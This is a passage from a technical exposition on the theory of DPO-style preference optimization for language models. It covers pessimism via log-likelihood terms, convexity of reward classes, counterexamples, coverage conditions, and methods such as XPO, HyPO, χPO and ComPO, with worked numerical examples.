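$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}J(r,\pi)=\beta\log Z_r-\beta D_\Pi(r),\qquad D_\Pi(r)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r).$$

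The closed form therefore overstates the best attainable value by β times the smallest divergence between a policy in the class and the KL-optimal policy. With several prompts, the closed form and the divergence both become averages over prompts, and the policy must use the same weights for every prompt.

In the example, Z for the true reward is (e² + e + 1)/3 ≈ 3.70, so the closed form gives log Z ≈ 1.309. The best member of the family has θ ≈ −1 and a penalized value of 1.154. The difference, 0.155, should equal the divergence, and a direct calculation confirms it. The KL-optimal policy gives the best, middle and worst responses 67%, 24% and 9%. The best member of the family gives them 67%, 9% and 24%. It has the right probability for the best response but swaps the other two, and

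$$0.09\log\frac{0.09}{0.24}+0.24\log\frac{0.24}{0.09}\approx0.155,$$

when one keeps more decimals than the formula shows.

DPO produced θ = 1, far from the best policy in the class at θ ≈ −1, because DPO measures distance on the compared pairs, while D_Π(r) measures it on the policy's own responses. A separate reward model would avoid the problem with the same data and policy class. Suppose labelers make 60,000 comparisons, with 1% on each pair that includes the best response. The resulting 600 comparisons per pair are enough to estimate its reward gap with a standard error of roughly 0.1. Optimizing the policy against the fitted reward would then bring θ close to −1, where the expected reward is 1.42. DPO on the same comparisons ends at θ ≈ 0.91 with an expected reward of 0.85. Gopalan and colleagues point out that, for any policy class, two-stage training with an accurately learned reward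 cannot push the average reward below the reference policy's.

If the method accounted for the limited class exactly, the reversed problem, with the minimum outside, would be

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y^0\sim\pi_{\rm base}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y^0)\big]-\eta\beta D_\Pi(r)+\mathcal L_D(r)\Big\}.$$

The extra term has a minus sign, so the minimization favors rewards that no policy in the class optimizes well. DPO plus log-likelihood instead searches only the implicit rewards of the class, for which D_Π(r) is zero by definition. The replacement therefore removes the candidate rewards on which a limited model performs worst.

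Putting the term back would require a lot of computation, because evaluating D_Π(r) means finding the best policy in the class for each candidate reward. The replacement was meant to avoid this step. Exchanging the maximum and minimum would also need a new justification, because the original one relied on the policy class containing every mixture of its members. This is generally not true of the policies that a network with a fixed number of weights can represent.

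### Adding the log-likelihood term

The log-likelihood term is supposed to supply the pessimism that DPO lacks, so it is natural to ask whether it repairs the example. Take the preferred responses as the baseline, as Liu and colleagues do in their experiments. Labelers prefer the middle response to the worst in 73% of comparisons, so the baseline consists of the middle response 73% of the time and the worst 27%. In the limit where these two account for practically all comparisons, the minimizer of the combined loss satisfies

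$$\sigma(\theta)-\sigma(1)+\eta\left[\frac{e^{\theta}-e^{-\theta}}{1+e^{\theta}+e^{-\theta}}-\sigma(1)\right]=0.$$

The first difference comes from the DPO loss and is zero at θ = 1. The bracket comes from the log-likelihood term and is zero at θ ≈ 1.44. Solving for several weights gives the following policies.

| Weight η (with β = 1) | θ | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
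| 0 (DPO alone) | 1.00 | 9.0% | 0.845 |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 8.1% | 0.846 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 5.7% | 0.852 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 4.5% | 0.859 |
| Limit of large weights | 1.44 | 4.3% | 0.860 |

The added term pushes θ further from the best value of about −1 and halves the probability of the best response. The expected reward still rises slightly because DPO's solution happens to lie almost exactly at θ ≈ 1.005, where expected reward is lowest in the whole family, so a small step in either direction raises it. The policy's expected reward stays below the reference policy's value of 1 at every weight.

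The term helps little here because it imitates the preferred responses, whose average reward is only 0.73, and the trained policy beats that baseline. The best response is missing from the preferred responses because labelers rarely saw it, but the term cannot distinguish it from a response that labelers saw and rejected.

With the reference policy as the baseline, the term instead pulls θ towards 0. At a weight of 1, θ falls to 0.25 and the expected reward rises to 0.93. As the weight grows without limit, the policy approaches the reference policy and the expected reward approaches 1, well below the 1.42 that the class can achieve.

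This protection fades as data accumulate, because η shrinks in proportion to 1/√N in the theory of Liu and colleagues. The weight that Cen, Mei and colleagues use shrinks at the same rate per comparison. This makes sense when the class contains the true reward, since the fitted reward improves with N and needs less correction, but the error from a missing policy does not shrink. If η = 1/√N, a hundred comparisons give a weight of 0.1. Even with the reference policy as the baseline, θ is already back at 0.77 and the expected reward is 0.85. More data move θ closer to 1, the value DPO alone would give.

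### The right policies without their averages

The one-parameter family fails because it lacks the true reward, even though its implicit rewards form a straight line and so are a convex set. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, construct the opposite case, where the reward class contains the true reward but is not convex. Their policy class consists of exactly the KL-optimal policies for the candidate rewards. Both inclusions between rewards and policies hold exactly, yet DPO plus log-likelihood loses its guarantee.

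The method does not meet the standard of single-policy concentrability. Huang and colleagues measure how well data from the reference policy cover another policy by averaging the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over that other policy's responses. This average, the concentrability coefficient, is 1 only when the policy is the reference itself, so a method that meets the standard is never much worse than the reference.

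The construction has two equally likely prompts, four possible responses a₀ to a₃, and a dataset of n comparisons between responses generated by the reference policy. There are two candidate rewards, r₁ and r₂, and both assign 0.5 to a₀ and 0 to a₃. The true reward r₁ assigns 1 to a₁ and 0 to a₂, and r₂ swaps these two values on the second prompt only. For either prompt, the reference policy chooses a₀ with probability 1/2, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise.

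With responses this rare, the dataset may contain neither a₁ nor a₂. Each of the 2n sampled responses differs from both with probability 1 − 1/n, so the whole dataset lacks both with probability (1 − 1/n)^(2n). This probability is 6.25% for n = 2 and approaches 13.5% as n grows. Huang and colleagues use a lower bound of 6%. When the dataset lacks both responses, r₁ and r₂ fit the comparisons equally well.

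A sound pessimistic method should still do well, because always answering a₀ is safe. Labelers have seen a₀ many times, both reward functions give it the same value, and the policy that always answers a₀ has a coverage coefficient of just 2. The exact max-min policy almost always answers a₀. In its worst case, the valuable answer is whichever of a₁ and a₂ it is less likely to give, so it gains nothing by favoring either.

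The practical method solves the reversed problem of finding the reward whose best policy gains least over the baseline. The two rewards are mirror images and the reference policy gives a₁ and a₂ equal probability, so the rewards tie at every β and every weight on the log-likelihood term. The method may therefore return the KL-optimal policy for r₂, which strongly favours a₂, an action that is worthless under the true reward.

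The table gives the probabilities for the second prompt, calculated from the construction's formulas with n = 1,000. It sets β = 1/√n ≈ 0.032, following the schedule in Liu and colleagues' theorem.

| Response | True reward r₁ | Other candidate r₂ | Reference policy | Max-min policy | Policy from the reversed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 99.8% | 0.01% |
| a₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.1% | Nearly 0 |
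| a₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.05% | 0.1% | 99.99% |
| a₃ | 0 | 0 | 49.9% | Nearly 0 | Nearly 0 |

On this prompt, the true expected reward is 0.50 for the max-min policy, 0.25 for the untrained reference and about 0.0001 for the policy from the reversed problem. Training on the reversed problem has made the model far worse than the reference, which single-policy concentrability is supposed to prevent.

The argument fails at the exchange of maximum and minimum. The average of r₁ and r₂ assigns 0.5 to each of a₀, a₁ and a₂, and its KL-optimal policy is the max-min policy in the table. If the class contained this average, the reversed problem would select it, because its best policy gains less over the baseline than the best policy for r₁ or r₂. Without it, the reversed problem selects one extreme reward and optimizes the policy for that reward alone. The earlier class with only two values for an unseen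 response showed the same mismatch, though the resulting policy happened to be good.

The proof lets the tie break the wrong way, but the failure does not depend on this. With n = 1,000 and the β above, moving a little reference probability from a₂ to a₃ lowers the best attainable gain under r₂ and leaves the gain under r₁ unchanged. The wrong reward r₂ is then the only solution for any positive weight on the log-likelihood term.

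A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference and limits the damage on the second prompt. The first prompt makes this remedy costly. There, both rewards value a₀ at a small number ζ = log 2/(2 log n) and everything else at 0, so a good policy must move away from the reference to collect ζ. Huang and colleagues combine the two prompts into a bound that covers every choice of β. With a probability of at least 6%, the loss relative to always answering a₀ satisfies

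$$V(a_0)-V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\begin{cases}\dfrac1{16}, & \beta\le\dfrac1{2\log n},\\[2ex]\dfrac{\log2}{16\log n}, & \beta\ge\dfrac1{2\log n}.\end{cases}$$

The upper line covers the theorem's schedule β = 1/√n whenever n is at least 75. In the lower line, the loss can shrink no faster than 1/log n, and this lower limit falls below 0.001 only with more than 6 × 10¹⁸ comparisons. The exact max-min policy would also lose something on the first prompt if β were large, but it can use a small β without a large loss on the second. Huang and colleagues show that their method, χPO, which adds a stronger penalty for leaving the reference, achieves a loss of order 1/√n on the same problem.

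The construction changes with n, since a₁ and a₂ become rarer as the dataset grows. For one fixed problem with a small β, labelers would eventually see both responses, and the data would rule out the wrong reward. The result therefore rules out a guarantee that holds for all problems at a given sample size, but does not show that the method keeps failing on any one problem as the dataset grows. This limitation is not very reassuring for language models, because the number of possible responses is so large that any dataset misses most of the rare ones. The two-member reward class is a greater simplification, because a network can express many rewards between two extremes, and the size of the loss would depend on which ones it cannot express.

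### Which classes are convex

The exchange is safe if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and the other conditions of the minimax theorem hold. The linear rewards already discussed form a convex class, as do all rewards between 0 and R and all rewards with mean zero under a fixed distribution, but a finite class with more than one reward is never convex. Cen, Mei and colleagues also need a convex class for their saddle point. Their objective is convex in the reward because the policy's value is linear in it and the preference loss is convex, but that helps only if the class contains the straight line between any two of its rewards.

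Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not form a convex class, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs. For example, a network with one hidden unit that computes w·tanh(ux) for an input x, with adjustable weights w and u, can express tanh(x) and tanh(3x) but not their average. The average approaches 1 for large x and has a slope of 2 at zero, so the only possible match is tanh(2x). But at x = 1, the average is 0.88 and tanh(2x) is 0.96. A network with two hidden units can express this average exactly, but some averages of two-unit networks fall outside the two-unit class.

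Implicit rewards face a further obstacle because language models normalize probabilities one token at a time. The average of two implicit rewards corresponds to a policy proportional to the square root of π₁π₂, normalized over complete responses. Suppose two models each begin a two-token response with A or B, at 50% each. After A, one model generates x 90% of the time and y 10%, and the other does the reverse. After B, both generate x and y equally often. Multiplying the probabilities of whole responses, taking square roots and normalizing gives responses that begin with A a total probability of 37.5%. Doing the same separately at each token leaves A at 50%. To represent the average correctly, a model's first-token probabilities must account for how much the two original models disagree on later tokens. Some networks may learn this for some pairs of policies, but a fixed architecture doesn't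 guarantee it for every pair.

Huang and colleagues call convexity an unrealistic assumption for language models. Their counterexample does not measure how far a particular model is from satisfying that assumption, and a policy class that contains close approximations to the averages it needs might lose little.

### Why optimism does not need convexity

Reversing the sign of the log-likelihood term removes the need for convexity. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) studies training in which the model generates new responses, labelers compare them and the model updates after each round. Its method, XPO, minimizes the DPO loss plus a positive multiple of the log-probability of responses from the reference policy, which makes those responses less likely and encourages the model to try others. XPO relies on optimism, which judges a policy by the most favourable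 reward that fits the data. Either the policy earns a high reward, or the new comparisons reveal that the optimistic view was wrong.

Optimistic and pessimistic methods differ partly in whether the order of optimization matters. An optimistic method maximizes value over both the policy and the reward, and it can do so in either order, whatever the shape of the policy class. A pessimistic method maximizes over policies but minimizes over rewards, and swapping these steps can change the result unless conditions such as convexity hold.

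The proof of Xie and colleagues shows what takes the place of the exchange. Let π* be the KL-optimal policy for the true reward, and let e(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r*(y) be the error of a policy's implicit reward. For π* this error is the same for every response to a prompt, because it equals −β log Z. It follows that, for any policy π and any other policy ν,

$$J(r^*,\pi^*)-J(r^*,\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\nu}\big[\log\pi(y)-\log\pi^*(y)\big]+\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\nu}[e(y)].$$

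When ν is the reference policy, the first term on the right measures how much more probable π makes the reference responses than π* does. XPO minimizes this term together with the error on compared pairs. Since π* belongs to the policy class, the minimum is at most the score of π*, which is zero in the idealized objective with unlimited data. Realizability for the true reward is enough because the argument compares the trained policy with a single member of the class and never needs an average of two members.

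With the pessimistic sign, the same comparison shows only that the trained policy makes the baseline responses about as probable as π* does, or more probable. This gives a lower bound on the first term, but the proof needs an upper bound. The remaining terms involve the policy's errors on its own responses, and a fixed dataset may not contain those responses.

In the construction with r₁ and r₂, these errors account for the entire loss. On the second prompt, with the β in the table, the policy for r₂ falls short of π* by 1 in penalized value. The tie makes the first term zero, so all of this shortfall comes from overrating a₂. If the model could collect new comparisons, it would answer a₂ almost every time, and labelers would soon compare a₂ with a₀. They would choose a₂ in 38% of those comparisons, while r₂ predicts 62%. A few hundred labels would be enough to reveal the error, but training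 on a fixed dataset cannot collect them.

XPO's guarantee has conditions of its own. The policy's log-ratios to the reference must not exceed V_max/β in size, and the true rewards must lie between 0 and R. After T rounds, the best policy found falls short of the optimum in penalized value by at most a constant times

$$(V_{\max}+R)\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\rm cov}\,\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\,\log^2T}{T}},$$

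with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, which standard arguments extend to infinite classes. The coefficient C_cov describes how well one fixed distribution of responses, chosen as favourably as possible, could cover every policy in the class. It can be much smaller than the corresponding coefficient for the reference policy, and the method does not need to know the ideal distribution. The loss is still non-convex in the network's weights, so the theorem assumes that training finds its minimum.

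Without the optimistic term, collecting new comparisons may not be enough to find the better response. Xie and colleagues give a problem with only two responses in which online DPO, which samples from its current policy and retrains, can miss the better one for up to ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. This happens because the reference policy rarely gives the better response and DPO's objective has no term that encourages exploration. The online version of VPO also uses the optimistic sign, but Cen, Mei and colleagues prove its guarantee only for linear rewards, with a constant that grows exponentially in 1/β.

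## Uncovered responses and unbounded implicit rewards

XPO's guarantee assumes a limit on log-ratios that its loss does not enforce. DPO's loss does not enforce one either, with or without the log-likelihood term. A developer can clip an explicit reward model's output to a fixed range, but an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), grows without limit as the reference probability approaches zero and falls without limit as the policy's own probability does. If the reward class is bounded, a policy with extreme log-ratios corresponds to no reward in the class, so the inclusion Π_Θ ⊆ Π_𝓡 fails.

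Comparisons constrain implicit rewards only for the responses they contain. What can go wrong with a missing response depends on how probable it is under the reference policy:

- **Zero probability.** The log-ratio is infinite if the trained policy ever gives the response, and undefined if it doesn't.
- **Tiny probability.** A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 10%, has a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Its log-ratio is finite but can reach 230.
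- **Ordinary probability, but no data.** This is unlikely when labelers compare responses sampled from the reference. If a response has a probability of 10%, 22 pairs of samples will miss it less than 1% of the time. However, as Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out, developers often use comparisons that someone collected beforehand, and those responses may come from elsewhere.

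### One comparison, three responses

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the responses a, b and c from the first table, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset is a single comparison in which the labeler preferred a to b. Since a and b are equally likely under the reference, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi(a)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

This loss is lowest whenever π(b) = 0 and π(a) is positive, so it does not determine how the policy divides its probability between a and c. Liu and colleagues give an even split as one possible solution, but a policy that answered c 99% of the time would have the same loss.

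The log-likelihood term removes this ambiguity. With the chosen response a as the baseline, the term adds −ηβ log π(a) to the loss, and the combined loss falls towards its minimum as π(a) approaches 1.

This is not the solution of the max-min problem with bounded rewards. Let the reward class contain every function with values between 0 and 1, and let β = 1. The class is convex and compact, so one can exchange the maximum and minimum, and the reversed problem is

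$$\min_{r\in[0,1]^3}\Big\{\eta\big[\log Z_r-r(a)\big]+\log\big(1+e^{r(b)-r(a)}\big)\Big\}.$$

Raising r(b) increases both terms, and raising r(c) increases Z, so r(b) = r(c) = 0 at the minimum. Raising r(a) lowers both terms, because the derivative of the bracket is π_r(a) − 1, which is negative. The solution is therefore r = (1, 0, 0) for every positive η, and its KL-optimal policy gives 69% probability to a, 25% to b and 6% to c. The table compares this policy with the others, using the true rewards.

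| Policy | a | b | c | Expected reward | KL from reference | Penalized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.68 | 0 | 0.68 |
| One DPO solution | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.86 | −0.36 |
| Max-min, rewards from 0 to 1 | 69% | 25% | 6% | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| DPO plus log-likelihood | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

DPO plus log-likelihood has the highest expected reward because the labeler happened to choose the best response. A labeler would choose b 38% of the time, and DPO plus log-likelihood would then always answer b, for an expected reward of 0.50. The bounded max-min policy would get 0.60 in that case. It reacts less strongly because a single comparison cannot make the reward gap exceed 1, the largest gap in the class. The implicit reward gap between a and b has no limit under DPO plus log-likelihood, although the theorem of Liu and colleagues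 assumes rewards between 0 and some finite R.

More comparisons of a and b would fix only part of this. A proof in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) uses the fact that a finite optimal reward exists when every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Once some labelers have preferred b, the best-fitting gap between a and b is finite. But no comparison includes c, so its implicit reward can still fall without limit.

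### How probability moves to an uncovered response

Song and colleagues show that the opposite error, too much probability on an uncovered response, can occur even when the implicit reward is accurate on the data. They assume that the compared responses come from the reference policy, that true rewards lie between −R and R, and that the implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference policy's responses. The last assumption favours DPO because it requires the level of the rewards to be right, not just the gaps between them.

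Their proof uses three responses, of which the reference policy gives only y₁ and y₂. To simplify the formulas, shift the true rewards so that Z = 1. The KL-optimal policy π* then gives each covered response the probability π_ref(y) exp(r*(y)/β), and these two probabilities sum to 1. Now take a policy whose implicit reward is too low by √ε on both covered responses:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i)}=r^*(y_i)-\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad i=1,2.$$

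The squared error is exactly ε, so the policy satisfies the assumption. But each covered response now has only exp(−√ε/β) times its optimal probability, and the remainder goes to y₃:

$$\pi(y_3)=1-e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}.$$

With a squared error of 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. With β = 0.01, it is over 99.99%. The reference policy never produces y₃, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized value is −∞.

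This policy has the same DPO loss as π*, because lowering both implicit rewards by the same amount leaves their gap unchanged. The comparisons alone would allow y₃ to have any probability below 100%. The 63% limit comes only from the assumption about the level of the rewards.

Unlike earlier counterexamples, this one does not require arbitrarily large errors in the implicit reward or labelers who always agree. It shows that accuracy on the covered responses cannot rule out the bad policy, but it does not show that DPO training would find that policy.

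### What a bounded explicit reward prevents

Two-stage training avoids the infinite penalty if the learned reward r̂ stays between −R′ and R′. The log-ratio of its KL-optimal policy is r̂/β − log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the reference policy's average of r̂/β, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\|\pi_{\rm ref})\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E_{\pi_{\hat r}}[\hat r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\rm ref}}[\hat r]}{\beta}\;\le\;\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

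This holds however badly r̂ generalizes, so the policy's penalized value under the true reward is at least −R − 2R′. Song and colleagues point out that developers routinely clip or normalize explicit rewards, while DPO has no natural counterpart to this bound.

They use the bound to separate two coverage conditions. *Global coverage* requires π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every policy. Under this condition, DPO loses at most on the order of C√ε in penalized value. *Local coverage* requires the same inequality only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. RLHF with a bounded reward needs only local coverage, with a divergence limit of 2R′/β.

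For language models, neither condition gives a useful number. Suppose R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, so the divergence limit is 20, and some response has a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A policy that gives this response a probability of 8% has a divergence of only about 18, but its ratio for the response is 8 × 10⁹⁸. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded divergence can allow exponentially large ratios, and they assume the constant is reasonably small. For the same reason, they conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot achieve single-policy concentrability, which earlier work obtained through explicit pessimism.

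The closed form gives a more useful limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL-optimal policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At that β, a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁸ can reach only about 0.02%, however much the reward model overrates it, but one with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴ can reach 69%.

In their appendix, Song and colleagues give an example of what happens without such a limit. One response has probability 1/n⁴ under the reference policy, and the implicit reward is too high by n for that response and correct for all others. The mean squared error under the reference policy is therefore n²/n⁴ = 1/n². At n = 10 and β = 0.1, the error is 0.01, but the odds of the response rise by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, so the policy almost always gives it. As n grows, the error approaches zero while the divergence KL(π_ref‖π)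 grows without bound.

Bounding the rewards also gives less protection as β shrinks. With β = 1/√N and 60,000 comparisons, the bound matters only for responses with probability below roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁶.

In the two-stage method that Song and colleagues analyse, the advantage of online methods comes from the bound on the explicit reward and from a KL penalty that covers the policy's own responses. Labelers never see these new responses, and the reward model learns only from the original comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, instead attributes the advantage to online methods' ability to explore high-reward responses that the data missed, but the proof doesn't rely on this.

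### What the log-likelihood term adds

The log-likelihood term does penalize the policy that moves 63% of its probability to y₃, but only slightly. Each covered response's log-probability is √ε/β lower than under π*, so the term rises by

$$\eta\beta\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\beta}=\eta\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

With η = 0.005, the weight Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, and ε = 0.01, the increase is 0.0005. The exact max-min objective includes the KL penalty itself, which is infinite for this policy and rules it out at any positive weight.

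The discrepancy arises where the derivation replaces the policy's own responses with baseline responses, which requires r − β log(π_r/π_ref) to be equal for both. If the policy gives positive probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference, no finite reward satisfies this requirement. If the reference probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of zero, the equality holds for the policy's implicit reward, but that reward is about 23 for y₃ at β = 0.1. An implicit reward this large offsets the KL penalty, whereas a reward between 0 and 1 could not.

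The next table applies this to all three kinds of missing response. In every row, β = 0.1, and the policy gives the missing response 63% and divides the rest in the same proportions as the reference. The third column shows the increase in −log π for a covered response, before multiplying by ηβ. The last column shows the highest probability the missing response could have under a reward between 0 and 1.

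| Reference probability | Log-ratio | Increase in −log π | KL from reference | Highest probability with bounded rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 1.00 | Infinite | 0 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 1.00 | 145 | 2 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 99.96% |

The log-likelihood term is almost the same in every row because it depends only on how much probability the covered responses have lost. The KL divergence also depends on which responses gained that probability. At this β, however, neither the KL penalty nor the bound on rewards gives much protection for a response with a reference probability of 10%, so protection has to come from pessimism.

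The DPO loss does not change when covered responses lose probability in equal proportion, so even a small penalty, with any η > 0, makes the exact minimizer move that probability back. In a neural network, however, the weights that determine the probability of y₃ also affect other responses. A change in the weights that moves 63% of the probability to y₃ still lowers the total loss if it reduces the average DPO loss by more than 0.0005, which is less than 0.1% of its starting value of log 2 ≈ 0.693.

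### Restricting the policies

Some papers exclude such policies from their theory. Liu and colleagues limit the policy's support, and *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) fixes in advance a class in which all relevant log-ratios are finite. For its online analysis, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all policies give positive probability to the same set of responses. These assumptions make the formulas well defined, but they all still allow very large log-ratios, such as 230.

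Ordinary language models also satisfy them, because their final softmax gives every token, and therefore every finite response, a positive probability. The construction with a reference probability of exactly zero therefore does not literally apply. With 10⁻¹⁰⁰ in place of zero, the penalized value is finite, but the KL penalty is still about 14.5 at β = 0.1, which no gain in reward could offset if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Global coverage also holds in this case, but the coverage constant is at least 10¹⁰⁰ if the policy class contains all policies.

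Fixing the support therefore removes the infinities but does not restore the reward class. To restore it, the policy class would have to limit the gap between any two log-ratios for the same prompt to at most R/β, for rewards between 0 and R. The standard architecture does not impose this limit, and checking it for every possible response to a prompt is not feasible.

### Generalization through shared features

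A stronger reply is that training a neural network on one comparison also changes its probabilities for other responses, which can supply the missing information.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a log-linear policy and three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference policy gives each response probability ⅓, and labelers compare only y₁ and y₂. Song and colleagues print the true reward weights as (10, 1), which makes the covered response y₁ the best, but their conclusion requires (1, 10). With those weights, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, and the best response is y₃, which labelers never see.

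The comparisons show that y₂ is better than y₁ by 4.5. Going from y₁ to y₃ changes the features in the same direction and by twice as much, so the model's predicted gap between y₁ and y₃ is 9. With β = 1, the trained policy gives y₃ a probability of 98.9%. The probability of y₂ falls from 33% to 1.1%, even though labelers preferred it in 99% of comparisons. A fall in the probability of chosen responses therefore doesn't always indicate failure.

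In this example, the log-likelihood term raises the probability of the chosen response, which is nearly always y₂, and so works against the correct inference about y₃. With unlimited comparisons, the policy that minimizes the combined loss gives y₃ a probability of 98.4% at η = 0.005, but only 52% at η = 1. The expected reward falls from 9.9 under DPO to 7.1 at η = 1. With linear rewards, however, the comparisons determine the value of y₃, so an exact max-min method with enough of them would not treat that value as uncertain.

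Song and colleagues also ran this comparison on synthetic data. In one test, 100 responses shared 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 responses. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses. In another test, 500 responses shared no features, and comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the other half, whose rewards could have been anything.

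The second result may depend on how the policy turns its weights into probabilities. Suppose each response has its own weight w and all the weights start equal. If probabilities are proportional to e^w, each gradient step raises the chosen response's weight by exactly as much as it lowers the rejected one's. Because the exponential is convex, the covered responses gain total probability and the uncovered ones lose it. If probabilities are proportional to w itself, small gradient steps keep the sum of the squared weights constant. The sum of the covered weights then falls, so the uncovered responses gain probability. Song and colleagues call their policies softmax policies, but the formula they print has no exponential. If the experiment used that formula, the increase does not carry over to a real softmax. Whichever formula it used, the DPO loss does not determine whether uncovered responses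 gain or lose probability.

Training a language model on some responses also changes its implicit rewards for others that share features with them, but no theorem guarantees that these changes are correct. Implicit rewards can be accurate far from the data if the model generalizes correctly from the comparisons, but otherwise their error can be arbitrarily large.

### Penalizing the policy's own responses

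Song and colleagues propose adding the missing KL penalty back to DPO. They start from an ideal procedure that discards every policy whose divergence from the reference exceeds 2R′/β and then runs DPO on the rest. They prove that this gives DPO the same kind of local-coverage guarantee as RLHF. Their practical method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), replaces the hard limit with a penalty:

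$$\min_\pi\;\Big\{\mathcal L_{\rm DPO}(\pi)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})\Big\}.$$

At each training step, the current policy generates new responses, and the method uses their log-ratios to estimate the KL divergence and reduce it. This requires no labels for the new responses and no reward model. If the policy has moved 63% of its probability to a response that is very rare under the reference, most of its samples will be that response, with a log-ratio of about 230. The log-likelihood term, by contrast, does not use the policy's samples.

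The 2024 experiments trained small Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

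HyPO improved the win rate by 4 to 6 percentage points and reduced the divergence by 29% to 40%. DPO's divergence was finite, but the summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 69 means an average log-ratio of at least 1.3 per token. These runs used β = 0.05, for which the theoretical limit is 40R′. If R′ were 1, the larger HyPO model's divergence would exceed this limit. Song and colleagues do not know R′ for real preferences and choose λ by tuning.

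Sampling makes training slower. HyPO took four to five hours on the summarization task, while DPO took one to two. On general chat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO took 18 hours and DPO took three. HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. But HyPO also had a penalty on long responses in this task, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole difference. Song and colleagues report that HyPO still does worse at summarization than PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

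A KL penalty also does not return the policy to the reward class. In the example with one comparison, the policy that always answers a has a divergence of 0.80, well below the limit of 2 for R′ = 1 and β = 1. It would therefore satisfy a hard limit on divergence, even though its implicit reward gaps are infinite. The constraint controls the average log-ratio on the policy's own responses, and responses the policy never gives contribute nothing to that average. The constraint also does not account for which of the remaining responses might be poor, as a worst-case reward would.

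Chen and colleagues tested a related idea on newer models. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to a model's output layer and moves towards those that make chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. The online version also samples responses from the current model and takes smaller steps when their average log-ratio per token is high. The online version had higher length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than the offline version, rising from 16.2% to 17.4% for Qwen3-4B, from 12.4% to 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 40.0% to 42.1% for Gemma-3-4B. These are single point estimates, and the gain for Llama is small enough to be noise.

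Chen and colleagues' theorem covers a version of the method that rejects any step that would take the full KL divergence above a fixed limit. They state that the theorem does not apply to the practical method, which does not enforce this limit. They also assume local coverage separately, because a bounded divergence does not guarantee bounded probability ratios.

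## Methods that weaken the assumption

HyPO limits how far a policy moves but does not address which policies the class must contain. Other methods try to reduce this requirement on the policy class. χPO changes the penalty so that fitting a single reward is enough for pessimism, and AuxDPO lets the fitted reward vary in ways that the policy cannot express. Others keep explicit rewards or combine several policies, though some of these still need a condition like realizability for every reward at a different step.

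### χPO: a penalty that tracks coverage

χPO keeps the form of the DPO loss and replaces the logarithm in it with another function. Huang and colleagues start from the concentrability coefficient C^π, the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. A pessimistic method should be wary of policies with a high C^π, so they penalize it directly. Up to scaling and a constant, it is the χ² divergence:

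$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}-1\right)^2\right]=\frac{C^\pi-1}{2}.$$

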